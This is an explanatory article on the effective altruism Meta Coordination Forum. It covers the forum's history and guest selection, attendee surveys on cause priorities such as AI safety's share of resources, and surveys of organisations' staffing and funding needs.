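# The EA Leaders Forum and the Meta Coordination Forum: Invitation-Only Meetings and Their Surveys of Priorities

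## What is the forum, and who is invited?

The Meta Coordination Forum is an invitation-only meeting of people who run, staff or fund organisations in the effective altruism movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) started it in 2016 as the Leaders Forum, later renamed it the Coordination Forum, and then gave it its present name. It lasts a few days and draws a few dozen guests. In several years the organisers or their partners have also surveyed the invitees, and the published answers are among the few public records of how this group wants the movement to use its money and staff.

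### The movement behind the meeting

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Its members sort the world's problems into cause areas, such as global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness, and catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They have never agreed on how to divide resources among these areas. One influential position is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists often favour work on existential risks, which are events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and many count AI among those risks.

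CEA runs much of the movement's shared infrastructure: the EA Global conferences, support for local groups, and the EA Forum, a discussion website that is separate from the meeting. Max Dalton, who led CEA from 2019 to early 2023, wrote in *CEA's plans for 2020* (2020) that CEA should promote the principles of effective altruism and leave the promotion of any one cause to others. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, was a project under CEA's umbrella in 2016, and CEA still handled its operations in 2020. Open Philanthropy was the movement's largest funder at the time of the surveys. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025 because it was working with a growing number of donors, and it directed more than $1 billion that year.

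The word "meta" in the meeting's name refers to work that builds the movement, raises money for it or compares causes. Direct work tackles a problem itself, for instance by handing out malaria nets or researching how to make AI systems safe. *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) describes meta work as "upstream" of direct work. For example, someone who runs a student group may never work on biosecurity, but may lead three people to work on it. CEA has other events for direct work, including EA Global and a Summit on Existential Security.

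### From 2016 to the present

CEA invited about 100 people to the first Leaders Forum, which had no particular theme, and 62 came. The next year CEA focused the forum more on building the movement, including community health, strategy and risks to effective altruism itself, so it invited fewer people. By 2019 the initial list had 58 names. That year's forum focused on the movement's goals, health and direction. Guests might discuss how much growth should matter compared with other aims, but how to present the ideas to newcomers was a lesser concern.

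CEA's public list of its own failings, *Mistakes we've made*, includes an entry on the Leaders Forum. Over the years CEA had invited more and more people from organisations with a longtermist outlook or a focus on global catastrophic risks, and it concluded that it should have stopped using the word "leaders" once the guests no longer represented the leaders of the whole movement. In 2019 Dalton already thought the name was probably a mistake, though some colleagues feared that changing it would confuse people.

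The change came in 2020, when the pandemic also pushed the meeting online. *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (Dalton, 2020) reported that 30 people attended a Virtual Coordination Forum on how effective altruism relates to longtermism and which audience it should try to reach. In September 2021, 40 guests met in person again, in the United States. CEA described the purpose as ad hoc collaboration between people doing meta work.

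The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Meta Coordination Forum*, gets some of the history wrong. It dates the present name from 2022, a year late, since CEA (2021) already used "EA Meta Coordination Forum" in its report on the September 2021 meeting. CEA is itself inconsistent, as its page of mistakes gives the name as "Coordination Forum" for both 2020 and 2021. The entry also says the meeting was renamed in 2020 to emphasise coordination and decision-making, and cites the page of mistakes for this. But CEA wrote nearly the opposite there, that the meeting was for building relationships and stimulating discussion "rather than making decisions for the community".

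The entry is probably right that CEA has held the meeting every year since 2016, but the evidence for 2022 is weak. Participants' surveys document the 2017 and 2018 meetings, and CEA's reports cover 2019 to 2021. The only evidence for 2022 is a comment on the 2023 announcement, in which someone said they thought the last meeting had been in July 2022. Another reader replied that they could find references only to the 2019 and 2020 meetings.

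The 2023 meeting had a more urgent purpose. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's most prominent donors, had collapsed in November 2022. CEA wrote in *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) that the crisis had eroded trust inside and outside the movement, and that the surge of public interest in AI had changed which policy and recruitment projects were feasible. Both gave meta organisations reason to reconsider their strategies. CEA expected 43 people in the San Francisco Bay Area in late September, and aimed to help them make better plans for the next two years, an admittedly arbitrary horizon. The organisers guessed that decisions made at the meeting would matter for months, and that relationships formed there would matter for years, until staff turnover weakened them.

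In September 2024, 39 people met near Santa Cruz, California, for a narrower purpose. CEA set out two themes for the structured sessions in *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024). One was the state of the EA brand, what the movement wanted from it and how to achieve that. The other was funding, especially how to find more sources of it. CEA chose these themes partly because guests had named them as two of the movement's biggest challenges.

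Much less is public about 2025. Moore and Hoeijmakers, of the donation-pledge organisation Giving What We Can, wrote *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (2025) for that year's meeting and posted it in mid-September. Ten days later, High Impact Professionals posted three more memos, on subjects such as sharing strong job candidates between employers. The wiki entry's list of related posts has no announcement, guest list or summary from CEA for 2025, so the location, number of guests and programme remain unknown. Nothing appears to be public about 2026. The wiki entry listed no 2026 posts in August of that year, but this is weak evidence, since the 2025 memos came out only in September.

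### How CEA picks the guests

CEA has described its procedure for three of the meetings, and it differed each time.

In 2019 Amy Labenz, who ran the event, drew up a longlist and asked some outside advisers for names. Three staff members (Labenz, Dalton, and Julia Wise, who works on community health) then voted yes, no or maybe on each person, often with comments, and Labenz made the final decision in light of the votes. CEA was looking for people who shaped the overall direction of the movement, whatever cause they worked on, and mostly passed over those who did research within one cause. CEA staff gave the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which matters a great deal to people in the movement who care about global health. CEA knew of nobody at the charity with both a strong interest in the movement as a whole and experience of building it, and doubted that the charity's chief executive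 would get much out of most of the sessions. Dalton conceded that the criteria had been somewhat loose, and suggested thinking of the guests as people whom CEA staff found it useful to bring together for a few days.

Four years later CEA consulted two senior grantmakers, Claire Zabel and James Snowden, who were also on the guest list, and took suggestions from the first people it invited. This time it wanted the guests to roughly reflect the balance of meta work being done, for example between encouraging donations, promoting the movement's principles and building a community around existential risk. Some guests made decisions as heads of organisations or teams, while others had expertise or worked somewhere that CEA thought the rest could learn from. After FTX's collapse, the organisers also warned that an invitation did not prove a person was trustworthy.

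For the 2024 forum, CEA invited people mainly for their ability to devise and carry out strategies on the event's two themes, brand and funding. Balance across meta work became a secondary aim. A few guests specialised in one of these themes and did not lead an EA organisation.

CEA published the names of guests who agreed to it, 31 in 2023 and 31 in 2024. Fourteen names are on both lists, so 17 of the 31 people named in 2024 had not been named the year before. Some of them may have been among the dozen who kept their names private in 2023, but the group is less fixed than the phrase "EA leaders" suggests. One commenter, who ran a regional EA organisation and objected to the absence of people in similar positions, sorted the 2023 names by function. The categories included grantmaking and fundraising, events, education, career advice, the incubation of new charities, and community health,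 along with senior people from Open Philanthropy, CEA, its parent body Effective Ventures, and the discussion site LessWrong. The 2024 list also included a journalist, Kelsey Piper.

### What the guests do there

Before the 2023 forum, CEA sent invitees a survey and asked for memos, partly to find out where they disagreed. It wanted to spend the meeting on disagreements that were important, that discussion might shift, and that bore directly on decisions. Several invitees later published their memos, on topics such as how fast the movement was growing and what role charitable giving should play in it.

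At the meeting, specialists from the main cause areas gave updates and took questions, then guests discussed strategy. In a closing session, they were to rank proposals for new projects and decide who would lead each one. Guests spent the rest of the time in one-to-one conversations and informal talk, which the organisers considered a substantive part of the meeting. In 2024, the organisers told guests to prioritise private conversations over the sessions and added practical training, including on how to deal with the media.

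Attendees do not vote on a common plan. CEA has insisted that the forum is not a collective decision-making body and that attendees remain free to disagree. In 2023 it expected most of them to make only "second-order tweaks to their models and plans". In the same announcement it admitted that it might have an interest in playing down the event's importance to reduce scrutiny. That caution is fair, because a meeting with no formal power can still matter when its attendees control grants and hiring. The session on project ownership also shows that the organisers wanted more than discussion.

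The results of that session are not public. CEA had promised to publish the projects that nobody had taken on, so that others could pick them up, but it dropped the plan in December 2023. It explained that earlier write-ups had attracted little attention, and that its team was too busy to check with each project's owner what could be made public.

### How CEA judges success

The fullest public assessment of the forum is *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (Solar, 2024), which reports answers from 35 of the 39 guests. They rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 8.94 out of 10 on average. Of those who answered, 88.5% found it more valuable than their usual use of the time, and 57.1% found it at least three times as valuable. More than 90% reported a better understanding of both themes. Solar also listed some early results, including new funding leads, plans for joint projects, and guests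 who had become more willing to speak in public on the movement's behalf.

Missing answers matter little here. The 57.1% is 20 people, who would still be a bare majority if all four people who did not reply had been unimpressed. The scores also fit with earlier ones. In 2019, 93% of respondents said the meeting was a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and 85% said the same of the online version in 2020.

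Indahouse, a commenter on Solar's summary, argued that satisfaction scores are close to useless as a measure of success, and that CEA should have set clear and, where possible, objective outcomes beforehand and measured those. Indahouse also thought improved understanding and morale were modest results for such a gathering. Ollie Base, one of the organisers, replied that not every event needs such stringent measurement. Base said that likelihood to recommend is a standard question in many industries, that CEA asks it at all its events, and that it is a useful benchmark of how valuable guests found their time. Base believed the meeting had made real progress on brand and funding, but granted that this view was subjective and hard to defend until the projects' results were clear.

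Base's defence holds for comparing one event with another, but CEA's experience in 2021 supports the critic. When CEA wrote up that year's meeting, 22 of the 40 guests had answered the survey, and all but three of them thought the meeting was a better use of their time than the alternative. CEA estimated, on what it called a rough and conservative reading, that they valued it on average at 10.77 times their usual work. The most common answer was between three and ten times, so a few very high answers presumably raised the average. Yet CEA judged the meeting a partial failure. It had not planned for American pandemic restrictions to last as long as they did, some key people could not enter the country, and the organisers thought the event might have been significantly less valuable as a result. The scores could not reflect the effect of their absence, because the people who were kept out did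 not fill in the form.

Solar promised to ask the 2024 guests again after six months. The wiki entry's list of posts, which runs to October 2025, includes no report of their answers. The memo by Moore and Hoeijmakers mentions one small outcome of the meeting. After the 2024 forum, Giving What We Can looked into building a community for people who take well-paid jobs to donate much of their income, but later gave up the idea.

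## How did attendees rank the causes, and did the priority of AI rise?

Attendees have put work on the long-term future at or near the top in every survey with published results. Since 2019, when the results first separated AI from other long-term causes, AI has had the largest share of any single cause. But that share has not risen steadily. It was about 30% in 2019, 47% in 2023 and 27% in 2024, and much of the variation probably comes from changes in the survey question.

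### Comparing four funds, 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours ran the first two surveys, mostly at the forum, and did not ask about AI separately. It asked people to compare donations to four funds, which covered global development, animal welfare, building the EA community and the long-term future. Each fund had a manager who chose its grants. In the 2018 wording, people imagined $1,000 going to the EA Community Fund and stated how much each of the other funds would need to receive to do as much good. Someone who answered $10,000 for the Animal Welfare Fund was in effect rating it a tenth as cost-effective as the EA Community Fund.

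Thirty-eight people took part in the first survey, though not all answered every question. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reported that the median answer rated the Long-Term Future and EA Community funds equally cost-effective, at 10 times the Animal Welfare Fund and 20 times the Global Development Fund. Individual answers varied widely, with a 3,000-fold difference in relative cost-effectiveness between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Many people also inverted their answers to one of the survey's harder questions, giving 1/x where they meant x.

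A year later, the Long-Term Future Fund had moved ahead of the EA Community Fund. According to 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), the median of 27 answers put it at 1.67 times as cost-effective. The Animal Welfare Fund was rated a tenth as cost-effective as the EA Community Fund and the Global Development Fund a twentieth, the same as before. Many respondents disagreed about the Long-Term Future Fund, and the 10th percentile answer put it at only 0.16 times as cost-effective as the EA Community Fund.

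80,000 Hours also counted how many people rated each fund the best of the four, splitting the vote in a tie. The Long-Term Future Fund's share rose from 51% in 2017 (11.75 of 23 votes) to 64% in 2018 (18 of 28). Had its share stayed at 51%, it would have received about 14 votes in 2018, so the increase in share amounts to fewer than four votes.

Neither result is strong evidence of how attendees ranked AI, because the Long-Term Future Fund was never only an AI fund. The funds were also imperfect proxies for their causes. Nick Beckstead managed both of the top-rated funds, and 80,000 Hours pointed out that he had less other money to draw on for those areas than the other managers had for theirs. Respondents might therefore have considered an extra donation to him unusually valuable, whatever they thought of the causes. In 2018 the organisation asked whether the answers were also a good guide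 to the value of people going to work in each area. Three quarters of respondents rated this 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most did not think their answers depended mainly on who managed the funds.

### Dividing up the movement's resources, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 CEA and 80,000 Hours published answers to a different question, about what rough percentage of its resources the EA community should devote to each area over the next five years. They told respondents to count as resources some fraction of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible gifts from other large donors, and the skills and influence of the thousand or so most engaged members. Of the 56 people who received the survey, 33 replied. On average they gave 54.3% to long-term causes, 23.5% to near-term causes (global health, farm animals and wild animals) and 20.3% to meta work.

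That questionnaire split AI into two lines, one for scenarios in which advanced AI arrives relatively soon and one for scenarios in which it takes longer. The first received about 18%, and the two together received roughly 30%. Because of the split, no line averaged as much as 20%, and AI's large lead was easy to miss.

CEA never officially released the 2020 results, but 80,000 Hours summarised them in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). AI received 28%, meta work 23%, and global poverty and biosecurity 9% each. Another 9% went to "broad longtermist" work, such as improving how institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours noted that a larger share of attendees that year worked at longtermist organisations, which may have influenced the results, though AI's share was no higher than in 2019.

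CEA sent out the next published survey before the 2023 meeting, and 41 of 45 invitees answered, most of them in early August. This time CEA asked what or whom the community's work should be "in service of", and 38 people answered that question. They gave 47% to reducing existential risk from advanced AI, 14% to helping people in the near term, and 12% each to animals and to existential risk from pandemics and biotechnology. The rest went to other existential risks (7%) and to improving the long-term future in other ways (9%).

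In 2024 the AI figure fell back. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran the survey with CEA and 80,000 Hours and collected answers from 25 attendees during the meeting. AI safety came first with 26.8%, followed by global health (15.7%) and farm animal welfare (14.7%). Community building in EA and neighbouring movements received 10.2%, and biosecurity 8.2%. Most other causes received between 3% and 5%. In a separate question about broad areas, longtermist work received 45.2%, slightly less than the total for near-term work, which was split between animals (23.8%) and people (22.6%).

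These percentages are what people thought the movement ought to spend, and they differ greatly from what it did spend. 80,000 Hours estimated that in 2019 AI received about 13% of the movement's money and labour combined, while global poverty received 30%. It called its figures extremely rough and said that the $100,000 it assigned to a year of someone's work could be wrong by a factor of ten. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post estimated that 17.8% of Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024 went to its main AI programme and 46.6% to global health. So even the guests who gave AI 27% probably wanted it to get more money than it was getting.

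### Was there a steady rise?

AI's share of the ideal portfolio was under a third in 2019 and almost half in 2023, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2019 questionnaire let people set aside a share for meta work and the main 2023 question did not. Someone who wanted to fund a student group that would steer people into AI safety could count that money toward reducing AI risk in 2023, but would probably have put it under community building in 2019.

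One way to compare the years on the same basis is to remove the meta shares and rescale the rest to 100%. In 2024, community building had 10.2% and research on priorities 5.5%, so AI's share becomes 26.8 / (100 − 10.2 − 5.5), or about 32%. (The 5.5% comes from a comparison for which Rethink Priorities slightly rescaled its figures. Using that scale throughout gives 33%.) For 2019, AI's share becomes 30 / (100 − 20.3), or about 38%.

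| Year | AI share as published | Meta share | AI share without meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 30% | 20.3% | about 38% |
| 2020 | 28% | 23% | about 36% |
| 2023 | 47% | no such option | 47% |
| 2024 | 26.8% | 15.7% | about 32% |

The adjustment cuts the gap between 2019 and 2023 from 17 points to 9, and it leaves 2024 as the lowest year in the series.

One can also work in the other direction, because CEA asked the 2023 invitees how to divide resources between direct and meta work. They gave 68.3% to direct work. If direct work was spread over the causes in the same proportions as everything else, direct work on AI would get 68.3% of 46.6%, or about 32% of all resources. The series is then 30%, 28%, 32%, 27%, which is close to flat. The two methods' results differ so much because the 2023 invitees wanted nearly a third of resources to go to meta work, about twice the 2024 share. Neither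 method is clearly right. Several invitees said they could not tell whether some projects, such as AI policy advocacy, were direct or meta work.

Both calculations put the high point in 2023 and the low point in 2024, so neither shows a steady rise. The size of the 2023 peak remains uncertain. If the invitees had been a random sample, the spread of their answers would give their 47% a margin of error of around six points either way. Chance could easily explain a five-point gap between 2023 and 2024, but is unlikely to explain a fifteen-point gap.

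The invitees were not a random sample, though, and other differences between the years can't be corrected for. CEA chose the 2024 guests mainly for their work on the movement's brand and funding, and fewer than half of those it named had also been on the 2023 list. The 2024 question on specific causes was about financial resources, while the 2019 question also covered people and influence. Two invitees remarked in 2023 that the right split for money may be quite different from the right split for staff.

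The number of options probably mattered too. People dividing 100% among a list tend to give something to every item, so a longer list lowers the leading cause's share. The 2023 question offered six options, while the 2024 list was long enough that most causes ended up with a few percent each. Similarly, listing AI as two items in 2019 may have raised its total. Individual answers for AI in 2024 ranged from about 5% to about 45%, so the most enthusiastic guests gave it roughly what the average invitee had given it a year earlier. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in a year when AI kept advancing, so changes in the questionnaire and the guests more likely explain most of the drop.

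Rethink Priorities compared the results with those from 2019, leaving out 2023, and found a similar share for AI but big differences for other causes. Global health rose from 10.9% to 16.2% and farm animal welfare from 9.5% to 15.2%, while research on which causes to prioritise fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. These two questionnaires were more alike than either was to the 2023 one, so if the surveys show any trend over those five years, it is towards global health and animals.

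The survey organisers cautioned against relying heavily on these numbers. The 2019 write-up gave the cause data little weight because most people had probably answered very quickly, and considered it more useful for ruling out extremes, such as guests who cared only about the long-term future. The 2023 organisers warned that the invitees were not experts in allocating resources. In 2024 attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two commented that they had felt rushed.

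Attendees' written answers also show that they disagreed about AI throughout. In 2019, when asked what the movement might come to regret, one person named overfunding AI work, and another feared "making too big a bet on AI" that came to nothing. In 2023, three people worried that resources were shifting too heavily towards AI safety, while another worried that the movement was not adjusting enough to AI progress.

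### Should AI safety be part of effective altruism?

A person can think AI is the most important problem and still want less of EA's money to go to it, for instance because other funders now support that work. The 2023 and 2024 surveys therefore included statements about how EA and the field of AI safety should relate, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

In both years the guests wanted AI safety to depend much less on the effective altruism movement. The 2023 invitees gave an average of 5.7 to the statement that AI safety should include many more people who are not into effective altruism, as global health and animal welfare already do. They gave 5.4 both to having separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities and to doing most AI safety outreach without presenting EA ideas. But they still wanted the movement to cover AI safety,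 and gave 5.6 to the statement that most EA outreach should include it as a cause.

Opinion was more divided on whether "we should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas". The 2023 average was 4.5, slightly above the midpoint. In 2024 it fell by more than a point, and those who disagreed felt more strongly than those who agreed. Rethink Priorities calculated a 0.002 probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. This was the only statement on which the two years differed significantly. Testing several statements makes it more likely that one will look significant by luck, but 0.002 is low enough to remain significant after correcting for the six statements in the 2023 summary.

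The drop probably reflects a real difference between the two groups of attendees, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Rethink Priorities cautioned that the change in guests could explain it. People whom CEA had picked for their work on the EA brand might well be reluctant to see one cause take it over. Because the samples were small, only large differences could have reached significance, so the lack of significant change on the other statements is weak evidence that opinion stayed the same.

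### What AI safety experts thought

Before the 2023 meeting, the organisers also wrote to 54 people who worked on AI safety at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. They asked what percentage of the movement's talent and money should go to AI safety over the next one to two years, and told them to assume that the current figure was 30%. In Justen, Base and Li's summary of the 19 replies, the direct answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%.

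This is a surprisingly wide range for people who had chosen to work on the problem. One expert gave one of the lower answers, 25%, because they were not very excited about how the field was using its existing resources, but thought the right figure might be above 30%. Another, who expected very powerful AI very soon, could imagine anything from somewhat less than the present share to everything. A few others doubted that extra spending on AI safety was currently effective compared with the alternatives. The experts mostly disagreed about what more money could achieve, which the survey of invitees did not separate from the importance of the cause.

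The experts' views on AI safety's relationship with effective altruism were similar to the invitees'. They were also divided over whether to promote AI safety above other EA ideas, and a majority favoured separate student groups at the top 20 universities. Most also agreed that EA-branded organisations that want to contribute to AI safety should generally drop the brand. Yet a majority thought that engaging with effective altruism improved people's AI safety work, for example by encouraging them to take risks seriously and set sensible priorities. Justen and colleagues advised treating that last finding with caution, because CEA was less likely to know experts who thought the opposite.

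### The debate in 2025

No later survey appears to be public. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry, organisers have surveyed attendees at every meeting and published only some of the results, but that text dates from October 2024 and does not cover later meetings. The entry's list of related posts, in a copy from August 2026, includes no survey from 2025 or 2026. The best public evidence of what attendees thought about AI in 2025 is therefore a pair of essays that began as memos for that year's forum.

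In October 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, posted *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which describes two attitudes he had met among people in the movement. Some, especially those deeply involved in AI safety, saw effective altruism as a legacy movement that would fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and charitable giving. He argued for a third course, in which the movement takes on the job of making the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well.

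He meant much more by this than AI safety as people usually understand it. His list of neglected areas includes the welfare and rights of AI systems, the character that developers give them, AI-driven persuasion, the governance of space, and the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. MacAskill suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on causes outside the classic ones for now, rising to 30% or more. He also suggested that such causes make up 30% or more of the movement's teaching material. Work on global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biosecurity would continue.

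MacAskill mainly argued that these areas matter at least as much in total as technical AI alignment and biosecurity, and that far fewer people are preparing to enter them. AI safety already had fellowships, prestige and, at some companies, starting pay of around $1 million a year including equity. He also thought the movement lacked intellectual direction and that new questions would revive it. He conceded that few organisations in the new areas could employ anyone, so most people would have to prepare now and switch later. He also conceded that his case would look weak to someone who thought an AI takeover very likely, because reducing that risk would then be nearly all that mattered.

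Some of MacAskill's causes had come up at the forum before. In the 2019 and 2023 surveys, invitees estimated the probability that some cause deserved over 20% of the movement's resources while receiving little attention. The median estimate fell from 36.5% in 2019 to 10% in 2023, so by then most invitees doubted that they had overlooked anything so large. But three of the 2023 invitees suggested digital sentience as a candidate and two suggested governance after the arrival of AGI, both of which are close to items on MacAskill's list.

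MacAskill recommended a recent post by Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours and had also written a memo for the meeting. Koehler argued that 80,000 Hours should keep teaching effective altruism even though it now focused on helping people make AI go well. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do that, Koehler argued, so the effort needs people who can think for themselves and change course. Koehler also argued that it needs people with explicit moral commitments, because AI will raise new moral questions and because money, hype and politics will pull the field in other directions. Koehler thought effective altruism supplied such people better than the alternatives, and that building a new movement for the purpose would be slow and likely to fail.

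Koehler considered the objection that research agendas in AI safety are now taking shape, so the field can rely more on ordinary professionals. Koehler agreed that this was true of some areas, such as the governance of computer chips, but thought people were still largely unsure how to proceed. A reader objected more harshly that effective altruism's AI safety work had become a recruitment programme for the AI company Anthropic. Another reader replied that, in their experience, people from the movement made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but more than four fifths of those working on the least glamorous safety projects.

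Two essays show a problem with asking for AI's share, though they are no substitute for a survey of the guests. MacAskill argued that it is confusing to treat AI as a cause area, because a forecast of rapid AI progress has implications for nearly every cause, including how to make sure the world's poorest people benefit. Someone who accepted this might list money for AI welfare, or for protecting democracy from AI-assisted coups, under different headings. The share for "AI safety" could then fall even as more of the movement's work was about AI.

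## What staff and money did the organisations say they needed?

From 2017 to 2019, forum attendees more often said their organisations were held back by a shortage of people with particular skills than by a shortage of money. Many respondents valued a recent recruit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some at more than $10 million, but 80,000 Hours later advised readers not to base decisions on those figures. In 2024 the organisations at the forum said they could put another $86 million to good use within a year.

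### The "talent gap"

80,000 Hours promoted the term "talent gap" in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). It defined a cause as having a talent gap if one more paid worker of a certain type would achieve much more than a donation equal to that worker's salary. The effective altruism movement had grown up around the question of where to donate, and its most distinctive career path was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job in order to donate. 80,000 Hours thought too many people were choosing that path. In AI safety, for instance, Elon Musk had just given $10 million and Open Philanthropy had added the $1 million it thought the remaining good proposals needed, while other rich donors were waiting for researchers to fund. The main exception was the campaign against factory farming, where charities had plenty of keen volunteers but too little money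 to hire them.

80,000 Hours also suggested gauging the gap by asking leaders in a field how they would trade extra funding against new staff. It put this question to 16 organisations in August 2016 and published the answers in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* On a scale from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of funding), the average was 2.1. Yet their managers spent slightly more time on fundraising (12%) than on hiring (9%), which is odd for organisations that lack people more than money. 80,000 Hours thought that the right candidates might not exist, or that the organisations were putting too little effort into finding them.

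From 2017 it asked most of its questions at the forum, where many of these leaders were already gathered. Respondents now rated separately, from 0 to 4, how much talent and funding each constrained them. Between 2017 and 2018 the average rating rose from 2.5 to 2.8 for talent and from 1.2 to 1.5 for funding. The 2019 survey found little change.

The gap was narrower on a second question in 2017. Eighteen respondents estimated on average that they could do 36% more good if their funding doubled for three years, and 48% more if their pool of good applicants doubled. When 80,000 Hours gave larger organisations more weight, the figures became 28% and 49%, so the preference for applicants was stronger among larger organisations.

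In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a warning to the 2015 article and to both survey reports. It wrote that its talk of talent gaps had confused people, and that the pages might mislead anyone who did not also read a clarification, *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018). The clarification argued that fields are short of specific skills and hardly ever of talent in general. A gap often exists because the job needs a rare combination of abilities, so most able people can't fill it, even though the term "talent gap" sounds like an invitation to all of them. A typical hiring round accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. Even an organisation three times as keen to hire as the average would reject most applicants.

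### Which skills were scarce?

In 2017 and 2018, respondents named both the skills their own organisation needed and those the movement as a whole needed. The table gives the number of mentions for the most-mentioned skills.

| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | EA as a whole, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | EA as a whole, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement and wide knowledge | 20 | 21 | not offered | not offered |
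| Generalist research | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning and AI | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |

Judgement came top in 2017, then disappeared from the results because 80,000 Hours had replaced it in the list of options with narrower choices. These included the drive to set the right priorities (25 mentions across the two questions), forecasting (12) and broad general knowledge (9). The organisations probably still wanted people with good judgement.

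The rise of operations is harder to attribute to a change in the survey's options, since operations was listed in both years. Operations staff design hiring rounds, manage budgets and run offices, and 80,000 Hours thought people undervalued this work because it is unglamorous. In 2019 operations received 16 fewer mentions, a drop of about two fifths, and fell to sixth place. The organisers suggested that the movement had begun to fill the gap. They also noticed that respondents named operations more often as a need of their own organisation than of the movement, so some may have been too optimistic about other organisations' progress.

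In both 2017 and 2018, policy expertise was the skill respondents most often said the movement as a whole needed. It received 23 mentions each year, though only six or seven people wanted it for their own organisation. Respondents evidently saw most of the need outside their own organisations, but 80,000 Hours could not tell whether they wanted more people in government, in existing policy groups or in new ones.

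By 2024 the format had changed again, and Rethink Priorities asked attendees to rate, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit for each skill over the next five years. Leadership and strategy came first with 6.8, and management, policy expertise and media skills also scored highly. Most technical skills scored lower, and philosophical training came last with 3.0. The demand for media skills may partly reflect that year's focus on the EA brand, but philosophers had also been at the bottom in 2017 and 2018, which 80,000 Hours attributed to a surplus of philosophy graduates.

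These lists are a poor basis for choosing what to study. In 2016, seven of the 16 organisations were looking for web developers, but a year later nobody named web development as a need of the movement as a whole. 80,000 Hours pointed out that organisations tend to think about the next year or so, while someone investing in a career needs to know what will be scarce in 5 to 20 years.

### How much is a recruit worth?

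In 2016, 80,000 Hours also asked organisations how much in donations would make them indifferent between hiring and not hiring the last person they took on. The 12 answers had a median of $307,000 and a mean of $505,000. But the question did not specify whether the donations were annual or one-off, and 80,000 Hours later acknowledged that the true median could be as low as $77,000 and the true mean as low as $126,000.

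The 2017 version asked respondents to imagine that a typical recent hire had not been available, to them or to anyone else, for a further three years, and to say how much money would make up for it. The 2018 version asked about someone already on the staff who had to stop working for three years. In 2024 Rethink Priorities replaced this with three questions, also asked about both junior and senior staff.

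| Year | What respondents valued | Junior, mean | Senior, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A recent hire, unavailable to anyone for three years | $1.2m | $7.6m |
| 2018 | A recent hire, who stops all work for three years | $1.05m | $7.4m |
| 2024 | Hiring the first choice instead of the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024 | Filling the role instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1.45m |
| 2024 | A person of similar potential joining the EA community | $2.04m | $7.31m |

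One answer raised the 2017 mean for senior staff from $3.6 million to $7.6 million. 80,000 Hours checked that the answer was not an error but did not publish it. There were about 24 answers, so this one was roughly $100 million (24 × 7.6 − 23 × 3.6 ≈ 100), more than all the others combined. The medians, $1.0 million for senior staff and $250,000 for junior staff, give a better idea of a typical answer.

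In 2018 the median for senior staff tripled to $3.0 million and the median for junior staff rose to $450,000, while both means fell slightly. Nine of the 27 people who answered about senior staff wanted $10 million or more. 80,000 Hours considered the results very similar to the previous year's, but warned that respondents might have been influenced by reading those earlier results.

Even if every answer had been accurate, the 2017 and 2018 figures would not show how much an organisation gains from one more applicant. They concern people the organisation had already found, vetted and, in most cases, trained. They also leave out the runner-up, who would have taken the job if the successful candidate had not applied. In the 2024 answers, getting the first choice rather than the second was worth only about a third as much as filling the role at all, for both junior and senior roles.

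Most applicants are also not the first choice. Suppose 100 people apply for a junior job and each is equally likely to be the best. One more similar applicant would have about a 1% chance of being the best, and would then be worth $88,737 more to the organisation than the runner-up, so the expected gain is roughly $900. With ten applicants, it would be about $8,000. The figure would be higher for someone with good reason to think they are an outstanding fit, but still far below $1 million.

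### What happens to the runner-up?

When an organisation hires one candidate over another, the world can gain more than the organisation does, because the runner-up is free to do something else. AGB, a commenter on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018), explained this with an example. Candidate A would produce $500,000 of value a year in a job and candidate B $400,000, so the organisation should pay at most $100,000 a year to get A instead of B. But if B then finds other work that is nearly as useful, A's decision to apply has added close to $500,000. AGB had once assumed B would find such work, but now thought it more likely than not that B would spend a long time unemployed, or keep an ordinary job and donate much less than these sums. In that case A has added little more than $100,000.

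The same disagreement came up over the 2024 results. Vasco, a reader, divided the value of a person joining the community by the advantage of a first-choice hire over a second choice. This implied that a typical junior recruit would fill about 40 roles and a senior one about 16. At three years per junior role and ten per senior role, their careers would last 121 and 161 years. Vasco had used $50,737 for the advantage of a first-choice junior hire, but the published figure is $88,737, which shortens the junior career to about 69 years and leaves the senior one absurdly long.

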